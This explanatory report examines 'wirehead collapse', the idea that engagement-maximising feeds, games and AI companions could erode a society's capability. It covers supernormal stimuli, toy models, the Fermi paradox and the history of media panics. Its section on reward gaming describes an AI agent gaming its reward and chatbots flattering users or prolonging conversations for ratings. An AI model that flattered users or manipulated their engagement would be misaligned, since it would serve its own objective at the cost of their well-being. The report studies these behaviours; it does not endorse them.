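# Wirehead collapse: could engagement-maximising technology erode a civilisation's capability?

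## What "wirehead collapse" means

Wirehead collapse is the conjecture that a civilisation could lose the skills and resilience it depends on because its members come to prefer artificial rewards to the work that sustains it. The rewards people have in mind today are mostly on screens: short-video feeds, games, pornography, social media and, more recently, chatbots that act as friends or partners. Anders Sandberg, a researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, and the historian Thomas Moynihan use the phrase in an essay for The Conversation on the history of this fear. The phrase combines a word from science fiction with an idea from the study of animal behaviour.

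### Wireheading

Wireheading means getting reward by stimulating the brain's reward system directly, instead of by achieving what the reward normally signals. Food, for example, is rewarding, and seeking it keeps an animal alive. In the 1950s, experimenters found that a current through an electrode could give rats the reward without the food. Sandberg and Moynihan trace the word "wirehead" to a 1969 story by Larry Niven. It appeared in *Galaxy* magazine that January as "The Organleggers" and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* entry, was retitled "Death by Ecstasy" in a collection the same year.

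The story is set in 2123. A building manager and a police officer let themselves into a flat and find the tenant, Owen Jennison, dead in his armchair and grinning, with an electric cord running from the top of his head to a wall socket. In AbeBooks' extract from *Death by Ecstasy*, Niven calls the device a "droud", the transformer of a "current addict". Jennison has starved over weeks, and according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), the mystery is whether he chose to die this way or somebody wired him up so that he could not escape.

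Writers now use the word more loosely. The *Wireheading* entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, starts with the electrode but also allows a broader sense that covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the thing people value. The essayist Brian Tomasik includes drugs because they also fake the signal. In the strict sense, nobody watching a video feed is wireheading. The pictures and sounds reach the reward system in the ordinary way, through the eyes and ears, and some of them convey a good joke or real news of a friend. The "wirehead" in wirehead collapse is therefore a comparison. To support it, someone has to show that the reward from a feed, like the reward from the electrode, crowds out the activities it used to accompany. The usual argument that it might draws on examples from birds.

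### Supernormal stimuli

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial, exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the real thing. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen discovered the effect while studying what triggers instinctive behaviour. Deirdre Barrett's encyclopedia entry *Supernormal Stimuli* (2016) describes how he and his students built dummies, some of them deliberately unrealistic, and watched which ones animals treated as real. A male stickleback defending its territory would ignore a fish-shaped model without a red belly, but would violently pursue objects that looked very little like fish if they had a red underside. The stickleback was responding to the red colour that normally accompanies a rival, even when no rival was there.

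When a response depends on a cue, an experimenter can exaggerate the cue. In the 1930s Tinbergen found that birds that laid small, pale blue eggs speckled with grey preferred to sit on giant plaster dummies, bright blue with black polka dots, as Barrett recounts in *Supernormal stimuli*, an article for The Scientist. The birds neglected their own young for the fakes. An object that combines several cues may draw a stronger response than almost anything in nature, according to *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*.

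The polka dots that retellings tend to emphasise hardly mattered to at least one kind of bird. In the 1950s and 1960s, Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, painted about two hundred fake eggs with different patterns, made others that were square, flat or enormous, and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The gulls took little notice of pattern or colour, the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports. They ignored flat eggs but went to great lengths to retrieve big rounded ones. The basic finding still holds, since the gulls preferred a larger-than-life egg, but Baerends had to experiment to learn which exaggerations worked. For people too, being colourful, loud or popular does not make a product a supernormal stimulus.

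The human counterparts of the egg's size are fitness cues, signals such as sweetness or social approval that once went with survival and reproduction and that people pursue for their own sake. Somebody who enjoys a sweet taste is not usually thinking about calories, so a product can deliver the taste, or the approval, with little of what used to come with it. *Machine Love* (2023) distinguishes how attractive a thing is from how well it meets a need, and illustrates the difference with a simulation. Artificial agents have a set of needs, modelled on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, and satisfy them by staying at particular cells. The experimenters added cells that appealed more strongly to the agents' need for belonging but replenished it more slowly. The agents preferred those cells and took longer to meet the need. Because the experimenters built the mismatch into the environment,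 the simulation illustrates the trap but doesn't show that any actual product is one.

Definitions of supernormal stimuli, or superstimuli, differ on whether they must be harmful, and this affects the whole argument. Barrett requires only that a supernormal stimulus draw a stronger instinctive reaction than the original. LessWrong's *Superstimuli* entry adds that such things are detrimental to survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. That makes superstimuli harmful by definition, so only Barrett's version leaves open whether they do harm.

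### Engagement-maximising technology

*Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes Barrett's observation that animals mostly encounter supernormal stimuli when experimenters build them, whereas humans make their own. The kind that matters most to the conjecture is engagement-maximising technology, which is any product tuned, by design or by machine learning, to increase the time and attention people give it.

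The design part is easy to see on any phone. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (2025) singles out infinite scroll and autoplay, which remove the natural stopping point at the end of a page or an episode, so people keep going unless they decide to stop. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) describes several more. Platforms give out likes, tokens and free items on an irregular schedule, so any visit might bring a reward. They also turn social approval into a number, which gives people a score to improve, and send notifications about it when people are doing something else.

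A recommender system, the software that picks what comes next in a feed, does the rest of the tuning through machine learning. It records what someone watched, skipped or shared, predicts which item will hold that person's attention, shows it, and adjusts its predictions based on the result. Tinbergen had to guess which feature of an egg to exaggerate, but a recommender can find the equivalent for each user by trial and error, without anybody at the company knowing why a given clip works.

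AI companions are the newest technology in this class. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) found that they readily encourage further engagement, on platforms that are developing ways to charge for it, such as limiting how much a user can talk before paying.

The definition covers what a product is tuned for, not whether the tuning works or whether people are worse off when it does. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* describes a constant flow of dopamine, but a feed would fit the definition whatever its effect on dopamine. People also spend a lot of time on things they are glad to have done.

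### Three claims

Human capability is what people can do unaided, such as reading, calculating, sustaining attention, working together and raising children. Civilisational resilience is a society's ability to withstand a severe shock and recover from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, separates catastrophes that allow eventual recovery from those after which humanity never regains its potential. Its examples of recoverable catastrophes include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Europe's ability to rebuild after the Black Death is an example of civilisational resilience.

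Discussions of screens and their effects often run together three claims:

1. Artificial rewards harm some individuals.
2. Artificial rewards lower the average capability of a population.
3. Artificial rewards cost a civilisation its ability to survive severe shocks.

Only the third is wirehead collapse, and evidence for the first does not establish the third. Niven's story is about an individual. One man dies in a world of eighteen billion people, while the courts still issue permits, the police still answer calls, and the supermarket in his building still delivers food to anyone who phones.

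A product can seriously harm some people while barely lowering the population's average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three people in every hundred use a product so heavily that they lose a fifth of their reading ability, and that nobody else is affected. The average falls by only 0.6 per cent, and a gain of about the same size among the other ninety-seven would cancel it. A flat average therefore doesn't prove that nobody has been harmed.

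Harm to a person may also be unrelated to what that person can do. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) collects reports of people who felt heartbreak when a companion service changed its policy on sexual content, distress when it went down for maintenance, and grief when it closed. These reports are reasons to worry about companion services, but they don't show whether the same people can still do their jobs or bring up their children.

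Average capability is also an unreliable guide to resilience. A society's ability to get through a disaster depends on its specialists, stores, machines and institutions, as well as the general skill of its people. Average numeracy could fall for a generation while the country still trained all the nurses and grid engineers it needed. It could also hold steady while the few hundred people who know how to restart a dead power grid retired without successors, leaving the country more fragile than its school results suggested. Wirehead collapse also requires that the loss of resilience come from people's preference for artificial rewards, so a loss caused by war, ageing or bad schools would not count.

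### Deskilling and reward gaming

That causal requirement separates the conjecture from deskilling through convenience, which means losing a skill because a tool does the task, whether or not the tool is pleasurable. A student with an essay due in the morning could watch a video feed until midnight, have a chatbot write the essay and go for a run, or write it themselves. If the student watches the feed, an artificial reward has displaced the work. The conjecture concerns millions of people repeating that choice for years. If the chatbot writes the essay, the student still misses the practice, but no seductive reward is involved. Writing the essay is the only option that exercises the skill, and it is probably the least enjoyable of the three that evening.

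Writers on AI risk call the chatbot case "enfeeblement". Grey and Segerie describe it as people becoming dependent on AI for cognitive tasks they used to perform themselves, and they put it among the risks that arise without any single AI system behaving badly. A teacher who notices only that essays are getting worse cannot tell whether the cause is enfeeblement or the pull of the feed. The remedies are different, since neither a less engaging feed nor a ban on chatbots would fix both problems. Many students will do both in one evening, using the time a chatbot saves them to watch videos. But a student who finishes the essay and then watches videos for an hour may just be resting.

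The other related idea is a fault in machines. In 2016 researchers were training an AI program to play CoastRunners, a racing game, and rewarded it for picking up items along the course. The program learned to skid in an endless circle, collecting items, and never finished the race. Most researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, but some call it wireheading, and the shared word causes confusion. In CoastRunners the corrupted reward is the program's, and human skill is not involved. *What is wireheading* mentions a further use, from thought experiments in which a powerful AI with the goal of making humans happy pumps them full of heroin. The machine forces those people to become wireheads, whereas in wirehead collapse people drift into it by preference.

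A single product can combine the machine's fault with the human temptation. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* uses the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to shape a person's preferences in ways that serve the AI's short-term objective, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. Training an AI for users' approval can make it flatter them excessively. If the student's chatbot praises a weak draft because praise has earned it high ratings, it is gaming its reward by giving the student exaggerated approval, which is a fitness cue. This would harm one student, which is still two large steps from the fall of a civilisation.

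### The positions

People who take the conjecture seriously argue that products aimed at fitness cues are improving faster than people or institutions can adjust, and that the work a society depends on could eventually lose out to them. Sceptics reply that earlier generations said much the same about the pleasures and conveniences of their day, so the fear is more likely a preconception than a discovery. Others expect people to learn. Barrett (2010), for example, remarks in *Supernormal Stimuli* that humans are the one animal able to notice that they are sitting on a plaster egg and climb off it. Some hold that a society that chose artificial rewards might lose nothing worth keeping, provided the enjoyment was real and machines did the work.

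## The case that artificial rewards could weaken a civilisation

The argument for wirehead collapse joins claims about evolution, markets and learning that several writers have made separately. As a list of premises it runs:

1. Evolved minds pursue fitness cues, not fitness itself.
2. Technology supplies the cues more cheaply than the things they used to signal.
3. Competition between suppliers keeps raising the strength of the cues.
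4. People's resistance grows more slowly.
5. Human capability needs effort, and the cues displace that effort.
6. Nothing stops the process in time.

If all six claims hold, capability keeps falling until the society can no longer recover from a severe shock. The claims about cues and their price are fairly easy to accept. Most of the disagreement is over whether resistance lags, whether the lost hours would otherwise have gone to anything useful, and whether people would let the process continue once they noticed it.

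### Cheap cues and the market for them

The evolutionary part of the case comes from *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, a short essay by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) for the website Edge. Miller argues that any evolved mind must go by fitness cues, since an animal choosing what to eat cannot wait to see how many grandchildren the choice produces. Technology can deliver real benefits too, but Miller thinks it is better at delivering the cues. His examples suggest that this is because leaving out the real benefit saves money or effort. Fresh fruit juice costs far more than a fizzy drink with no nutrition in it, and keeping up with real friends takes more effort than watching *Friends*. He calls the pull of such fakes the "Great Temptation" and expects every technological species to face it.

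The juice and the sitcom support Miller's point about cost well enough, but his evidence that the economy has already shifted from reality to entertainment is weak. He writes that most inventions around 1900 were physical things like cars and vacuum cleaners, whereas by 2005 the companies receiving the most patents were usually ones like IBM, Canon and Intel, not Boeing. But chips and printers are also used in hospitals, design offices and aircraft, so a list of patent holders doesn't show what people did with the inventions.

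Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about AI and rationality, makes the market argument in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). He starts with a chocolate bar, which contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything a hunter-gatherer could have eaten. Buyers can taste the sugar but not how healthy the bar is, so the manufacturer has a stronger reason to improve the taste than to restore the nutrition.

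When games are close substitutes, competition gives each company a reason to make its game more addictive than it would if it had the market to itself. A seller without rivals might try to absorb players without ruining them, since people who lose their jobs can't pay a subscription. But Yudkowsky suggests that a company with rivals may take 50% of a competitor's customers by making its game 5% more addictive. He made up the numbers to illustrate the idea, but the reasoning is sound for close substitutes, because a small difference in appeal can decide where most of the customers go.

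However, people can see this coming and avoid the product. One reader replied under Yudkowsky's essay that he had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he strongly suspected he would get addicted. If enough potential addicts do the same, games that go too far will lose sales. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) explores a similar possibility in a mathematical model of competing apps. A rival to Instagram switches to extremely addictive content, which makes each visit longer but also repels people, so they visit less often. Instagram may still respond by showing fewer adverts to keep people's attention, and in some cases it ends up with more use than before. So repelling users does not necessarily end the competition for their time, though in this example Instagram competes by becoming less annoying, which is not the kind of competition Yudkowsky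 had in mind.

Competition may not be the main cause. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of research on manipulative interface design, found that scholars disagree. Some blame fierce competition, which forces companies to exploit customers' biases or lose out to others that will. Others blame a lack of competition, because users of a dominant platform have no better alternative. Either would give companies a reason to make artificial rewards stronger, but breaking up a dominant platform would help if the cause is too little competition and could make things worse if it is too much.

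### Slow resistance and lost effort

Miller claims that "fitness-faking technology" tends to evolve much faster than people's psychological defences. In his first example, the printing press, people read more novels and had fewer children, and only a few curmudgeons complained. He gives no evidence that novels reduced births, and much else changed over the same centuries. His claim about speed is easier to defend if those defences are inherited traits, because a company can test a new design in a week, while natural selection needs generations.

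But people also resist through self-control, and Yudkowsky gives a separate reason to doubt that this will last. He argues that willpower evolved to deal with ancestral temptations, and that too much of it was also dangerous, since an ancestor who could ignore hunger altogether might have starved to please the gods. So people have a limited ability to refuse, which takes effort each time they use it, and stronger temptations may use it up faster. Psychologists have had mixed results in trying to reproduce the experiments behind the idea that willpower is depleted by use, so that part of the argument is weaker than it looked in 2007. The simpler observation that refusing is tiring, and that a phone presents a new temptation every few minutes, doesn't depend on those experiments.

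Richard Ngo's blog post *The age of superstimuli* (2018) is also pessimistic about whether laws and customs can protect people. It describes an ordinary day of notifications, sugary cereal, a newspaper full of the world's worst events and an evening of gaming, and argues that defences against addiction usually lag behind new ways of causing it. Governments have struggled to ban addictive substances, and Ngo expects addictive algorithms to be nearly impossible to ban. Yudkowsky adds that regulators have more to gain from tackling spectacular failures, such as a publicised death after three days of gaming, than from tackling a low-grade harm spread over millions of people, such as each reading a little less.

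The premise about displaced effort covers several kinds of loss. Miller complains that teenagers neglect sport, homework and dating, which is a loss of practice. He also complains that graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology design computer games when they could be working on rockets for NASA. Those graduates keep their skills, at least at first, but use them for entertainment, and many could return to engineering in an emergency. Yudkowsky suggests a third kind of loss, which is that fewer children are born because the market keeps producing more tempting alternatives to having them, while chores such as changing nappies become no more appealing.

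All of these depend on what the cues replace. A child who watches an hour of short videos loses some reading practice if they would otherwise have read, but may lose nothing if they would otherwise have watched television or stared out of a bus window. Miller and Yudkowsky mostly describe cases where the cues replace something valuable, so their examples show how the loss could happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

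### What a catastrophic pleasure would need

Even if artificial rewards displace effort, people might notice and stop the process before it becomes dangerous. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger, who work on global catastrophic risks, take this objection more seriously than the earlier essays do. They begin by conceding that no addiction has yet become a global catastrophe. Alcohol, tobacco and opiates have done enormous harm, but they either spread slowly enough for societies to develop countermeasures or overwhelmed only a small part of the population.

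So the two researchers list what a "super-drug" would need in order to escape those limits. By drug they mean any means of stimulating the reward system, including a game or an adjustment to a brain implant. It would have to act globally, over a human lifetime, and on a large part of the population. To get that far it should:

- consist of knowledge alone, or of materials that anyone can easily obtain;
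- be simple to use;
- lead people gradually to higher doses;
- give its users a reason to pass it on;
- have long-term effects that are hard to see;
- look harmless, or even helpful, at first;
- overwhelm the police, the laws and the public campaigns that people would use against it;
- come with an ideology that justifies it.

Several of these are about timing. A pleasure that killed within days would frighten people away, and one that harmed them very slowly would give society decades to adapt. The worrying ones are in between, and become widespread before most people recognise the danger. Heroin doesn't fit this description because nearly everybody has heard what it does, but a prescribed painkiller fits better because a patient taking the first pill has no reason to feel alarmed.

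A video feed meets some of the criteria rather well, since it is free, takes no skill and looks harmless, and users send each other clips. It is much less clear that people need ever larger doses, or that parents and governments could not restrict it. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that the computer games of 2018 could not be catastrophic, since millions of people played them and only a few came to harm. They were more worried about future technologies, such as better brain implants or yeast that people could grow at home to make drugs. In 2015, researchers engineered a yeast that produced the opioid hydrocodone.

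They also think the variety of artificial pleasures offers some protection. Most people, they think, would rather move between many of them, which is something like an ordinary life, than press one button. They therefore judge it very unlikely that such technology alone would directly cause human extinction, since it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at the same time. They do think it could contribute to a society's collapse, alongside other troubles, through overdoses, neglected health and fewer births. It could also impair users' thinking, but they are mostly concerned with deaths and births, so the collapse they describe would be more a loss of people than of skill.

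### A toy model of decline and collapse

The six premises can all be roughly true and still lead to very different outcomes. A toy model created for this report illustrates the difference. Its numbers do not describe any real society.

Let K be a population's capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s be the share of its available time that it spends on practice. Practice builds capability, and disuse wears it away at a matching rate r:

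dK/dt = r(s − K)

Capability (K) stops changing when it equals s, the share of available time people spend on practice. People who spend all of that time practising end up with a capability of 1, and people who spend 60% of it end up at 0.6.

Let a be the attraction of artificial rewards, compared with an attraction of 1 for practice. If people divide their time in proportion to these attractions, the share left for practice is 1/(1 + a), and capability settles at the same figure. Capability halves when artificial rewards are as attractive as practice (a = 1), and falls to a tenth when they are nine times as attractive. However large a becomes, capability never reaches zero.

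The second version adds a feedback in which low capability also weakens resistance. For example, a child who reads badly finds books hard work, puts them down sooner, and so reads worse. The pull of practice is now K instead of 1, which makes its share of people's time K/(K + a). Capability stops changing when K = K/(K + a). Dividing both sides by K gives K + a = 1, so capability settles at 1 − a. It reaches zero when a = 1, a level of attraction that only halved it in the first version.

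| Attraction of artificial rewards (a) | Capability without the feedback | Capability with the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 |

Displacement alone can cause decline, but collapse also requires a feedback in which lost capability causes further loss. Evidence that screens take time from homework would therefore support decline but leave open whether collapse could follow. The two would also be hard to tell apart early on. In the table, at an attraction of 0.25, capability is 0.80 in one version and 0.75 in the other, a difference that measurements of a real population could not reliably detect.

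A feedback does not always cause complete collapse, either. Suppose schools and employers make everyone spend a tenth of the available time on practice, and people divide the rest as before. At a = 1, where capability previously went to zero, the equation becomes K² = 0.1, and capability settles at about 0.32. A fairly small amount of compulsory practice therefore prevents complete collapse, but not a severe decline.

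*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a published model of knowledge collapse in which people who work out answers for themselves also add to a shared stock of knowledge. People who get their answers from AI don't add to it, so the stock deteriorates, and eventually the AI's answers do too. But this happens only if people cut their effort sharply once the AI has met their immediate needs. Collapse is unlikely where professional norms, curiosity or institutional obligations keep them working.

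Battu (2026) models a harsher possibility in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*. The model concerns the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring, making mistakes and trying again. This ability declines when AI explores for them. That decline alone would be a loss but not a collapse, so Battu also assumes increasing returns, meaning that an hour of exploration rebuilds more ability where plenty remains than where little does. The assumption is reasonable for many skills. For example, a workshop with ten experienced machinists can train an apprentice much more easily than one where the last machinist has retired.

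With the values Battu chose for illustration, ability is about 0.95 when nobody uses AI and falls gradually to 0.5 as AI use rises to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Past that point the higher stable level disappears and ability falls towards zero. Removing the AI may not restore it. In the toy model, any remaining capability grows back to 1 once the artificial rewards are removed entirely. In Battu's model, ability that has fallen below a threshold keeps falling even after AI use returns to zero, unless people deliberately rebuild it through apprenticeships or protected practice. The threshold in this example is only about 0.05, so ability would have to fall very far before the decline could continue without AI.

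Battu models deskilling through convenience. The same equations could describe entertainment displacing exploration, but someone would have to show that this happens. Battu's link between capability and resilience may be more useful to the conjecture. Lost ability can stay hidden as long as the work is familiar. A hospital whose staff follow a program's recommendations may run smoothly for years, then do badly when a new disease arrives that the program handles wrongly. In the model, the chance of escaping an outdated routine falls exponentially as ability declines, so a loss that hardly shows in daily work can make adapting to a shock much less likely.

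### Rewards made to order

AI strengthens the argument because a video feed is no longer limited to what somebody has already filmed. That limit restricted how attractive a feed could be, since a viewer with unusual tastes got only the nearest match.

*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes the limit. It was built at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose platform has over 400 million daily users. One model predicts the subject and style of video a user would like to see, and expresses them as codes. A second model turns the codes into instructions for each shot, and software agents then produce the pictures, sound and effects. In one example, the system infers that a woman aged 25 to 34 is interested in baby care and good-value household goods, and makes a video to match those interests. The training aims mainly to increase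 users' responses, such as clicks, likes and purchases, while meeting minimum standards for quality and for how well the video matches the user's interests.

The company tried this on advertisements, where it raised revenue by 1.87% over a strong existing system. About half the gain came from better codes for choosing among existing videos, which leaves roughly one percentage point for generating new ones. When no stored video matches, the system shows the closest one and queues the missing one to be made later. This is far from an irresistible personal reward, and advertising revenue doesn't measure how long people watch or what they stop doing. Still, the system uses people's reactions to guide the making of new videos, at the scale of a major platform.

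Some evidence suggests that people like what generative models make. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) cites several studies in which people rated AI-generated work above human work, and attributes the mass appeal to how developers train the models. It also warns against mistaking the enormous quantity of this material for popularity. Platforms have little reason to hold it back. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that they pay for watch time, clicks and shares regardless of who or what made the content. YouTube requires creators to label realistic AI-generated videos, but says the label does not limit a video's audience or earnings.

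### Culture without human hosts

A broader version of the AI argument is about culture as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. They treat culture as something that evolves, in which ideas, customs and entertainments compete for people's attention and the ones that spread best need not be good for anyone. Culture can get people to do things that biology and economics would not predict. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a later post by one of the same researchers, gives the example of the large crosses people have put on top of Alpine mountains.

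According to Kulveit and colleagues, culture's need for people to carry it used to limit how harmful any part of it could become. A community that took up a ruinous custom tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the custom disappeared with it. AI weakens this limit because it can create and spread culture without human carriers. It also speeds up cultural change. Societies took decades to develop what the researchers call cultural "antibodies" to spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and they may have much less time to adjust to the next set of products. Some of those products will meet real needs. An AI companion, for example, can offer unlimited patience and affection at any hour, which few people can easily get from others.

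They suggest that, at the extreme, AI-driven content could become a superstimulus far more potent than today's social media and turn people into passive consumers of culture. They are less alarmed by a milder future in which AI makes most of the entertainment and people enjoy it. They write that this would not be obviously bad in itself, but that people would be less able to steer their culture.

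This overlaps with wirehead collapse but is not the same. People mainly lose influence, and they could do so while remaining perfectly capable. Where human skill does decline in their account, an important cause is that companies and workers stop investing in abilities they expect machines to take over. For example, a trainee translator might give up because the work is vanishing, not because of an artificial reward.

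The old limit on harmful culture also depended on neighbouring communities being able to replace one that ruined itself. A product that reaches every country within a year or two leaves fewer unaffected communities to do this. That is probably the best reason to think past addictions might not be a reliable guide, although critics have a good reply to it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include only the feedbacks that make things worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses in the economy lead to losses in politics and culture, but they give little attention to how people might react. As examples of such reactions, Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and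 demanded protection from AI. He also cites reactance, the psychological finding that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to regain it. He expects the effects to differ between countries because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions.

In the toy model's terms, Jedlička is arguing that the attraction, a, cannot simply keep rising. If people saw capability falling and blamed the feeds, they might organise to make them weaker, an opposing feedback that would bring a back down.

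However, his examples of revolt fit the economic side of gradual disempowerment better than they fit artificial pleasure. The Luddites and the screenwriters were defending their livelihoods against something that employers wanted to impose. People choose to open a video app, and may feel that a ban would be the real threat to their freedom. Jedlička allows for this, writing that some people may come to prefer AI companions to human relationships and could become a political force defending those companions. The differences between countries are a stronger objection to wirehead collapse, because they don't depend on users turning against something they enjoy. A few large countries that restricted the most absorbing products would preserve capability that others had lost. Everybody would decline together only if the world were much more uniform than it is now.

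Jedlička does not dismiss the danger. Societies have often corrected themselves in time, but he warns that judging the odds only from those successes would be survivorship bias. An uprising against AI might fail, and even in a peaceful future people could have permanently lost control.

### Why no aliens have been seen

Some writers have looked for evidence of wirehead collapse in the apparent absence of alien civilisations. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and by an estimate that Miller repeats, a species that kept multiplying and spreading could colonise all of it in a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Yet nobody has found an alien signal or spacecraft. After Hiroshima, one popular explanation was that intelligent species invent nuclear weapons and destroy themselves.

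Miller suggests instead that alien civilisations get addicted to computer games. A species that can build starships can also simulate the pleasures of exploration with much less effort, so it stays at home, devotes more and more of its resources to entertainment and fewer to its children, and gradually dies out. As Sandberg and Moynihan recount in The Conversation, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem had already suggested in 1964 that technological civilisations might seal themselves inside virtual pleasures. The biologist Gunther Stent made a similar proposal at a conference on extraterrestrial life in 1971, though he expected the aliens to end up more like hippies.

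This explains the silent sky only if every civilisation succumbs, because a single species that resisted and kept expanding could fill the galaxy in a few million years. Miller says only that "most" bright species probably die out this way, and he expects some lineages to resist and survive. If he is right, some civilisations should still be out there.

Some invented numbers show how demanding the requirement is. Suppose a thousand technological species have arisen in the galaxy, and each had an independent 1% chance of resisting. The chance that all of them succumbed is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If only ten species ever arose, the chance is about 90%, but then the silence is mostly because such species are rare, and the computer games explain very little. The numbers would change if something about intelligence made the temptation irresistible to every species.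 Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that it would, since natural selection should favour whoever is least interested, but they leave open whether humanity has enough time for that to happen.

Silence also would not show that a civilisation had collapsed. A civilisation could keep all its engineers, feed its people, and survive earthquakes and epidemics, yet have no wish to visit other stars. From Earth, we could not distinguish it from one that had forgotten how to make the journey.

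## The case that the fear is a recurring preconception

By the time Lem and Stent applied the idea to aliens, writers had been warning for about a century that comfort or pleasure would ruin humanity. In their 2021 essay for The Conversation, Sandberg and Moynihan argue that the longer an idea has been around and the more often it returns, the more we should suspect that it is a preconception rather than a conclusion drawn from evidence. They do not conclude that the fear is false, but they think wirehead collapse is almost certainly not among the most pressing risks.

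### From barnacles to Disneyland

Moynihan, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, finds that the fear first took hold in Victorian Britain, where industrialisation had made people's dependence on machines obvious. Their picture of the danger came from biology. The zoologist Ray Lankester noticed that parasites were often simpler than their ancestors, and his favourite example was *Sacculina*, a parasitic barnacle. It starts life with a segmented body and a head, then attaches itself to a host and turns into a shapeless blob that feeds off it. The barnacle no longer had to fend for itself, so it lost the organs for doing so. Victorians could easily imagine the same happening to people whose machines looked after them.

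These are the main writers in the lineage that Sandberg and Moynihan trace:

| Writer | Date | What the writer blamed | What the writer feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, satirist | Shortly before 1880 | Industrial machines | People wither into parasites on their own machines |
| Ray Lankester, zoologist | 1880 | Superstition and folly | People drift into being "intellectual barnacles" |
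| J. B. S. Haldane, geneticist | Between the wars | Automated ease | People lose their intelligence, as barnacles lost their heads |
| Aldous Huxley, novelist | 1932 | Pleasure drugs | The dystopia of *Brave New World* |
| Olaf Stapledon, novelist | 1930s | Skullcaps that stimulate the brain | Civilisation collapses amid illusory ecstasies |
| Stanisław Lem, novelist and futurologist | 1964 | Cinema, pornography and Disneyland | Civilisations seal themselves inside simulated pleasures |
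| Gunther Stent, biologist | 1960s and 1971 | Hippie drug use and "beat attitudes" | Civilisations turn inward instead of exploring |

Each account ends in much the same way, with people settling for ease or pleasure and losing the ability, or the wish, to do anything more demanding. But each writer blamed something from his own time. For Butler it was the machinery of the industrial revolution, for Lem a theme park that had opened nine years earlier, and for Stent the hippies.

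Stapledon is the most telling case. He described skullcaps that worked by "direct stimulation" of brain centres some twenty years before the psychologist James Olds put electrodes into rats, so the experiments cannot have given him the idea. Lem and Stent later used those experiments to illustrate a story that people were already telling, which is roughly what we would expect if the fear were a preconception.

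The fears in this lineage are less alike than they look, however. In May 1880, The Spectator printed the barnacle sentence from Lankester's *Degeneration* (1880) with the lines that lead up to it. In those lines, he asks whether the average European reasons any better than people did in the past, and he gives superstition, self-inflicted mental torment and a habit of taking falsehood for truth as reasons for doubt. Comfort, which is supposed to have been his worry, comes in only through the barnacle's biology.

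Butler also feared that convenience would make people lose skills, while Huxley's fear was about pleasure. Haldane's fear is somewhere in between. Among these writers, the fear that people will choose artificial pleasure over the work that sustains them goes back only to the 1930s.

The seven writers also did not come up with the idea independently. Haldane was a friend of the Huxleys and reused the barnacles. Aldous Huxley's brother Julian had written a comic poem in the 1920s about tapeworms that regard the loss of a brain as progress. So the list may contain only two or three ideas that writers passed around. Writers can keep repeating an idea without any new evidence for it, which supports the suspicion that the fear is a preconception. But borrowing among a few well-read men cannot show that people in general are prone to the fear. Public reactions to new media are better evidence of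 that.

### How a media panic runs

A media panic is a wave of public alarm about a new medium's effect, usually on the young. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and at the cinema. She wrote that many of them took in these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health.

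*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) places Preston's study in the context of radio's rapid spread. Americans owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936, about nine in ten New York households had one, and the children in them listened for one to three hours a day. Orben remarks that many parents now would be delighted if a child put down the phone and listened to a radio play.

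Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new medium becomes popular, adults connect it with some trouble of the day, and alarm spreads.
2. Politicians gain from taking the alarm seriously, and leave scientists to find the answer.
3. Scientists start again from the beginning, because they have no general theory of media to build on. They ask whether the medium as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later ask which content affects which children.
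4. Before they have settled much, a newer medium arrives and takes over everyone's attention.

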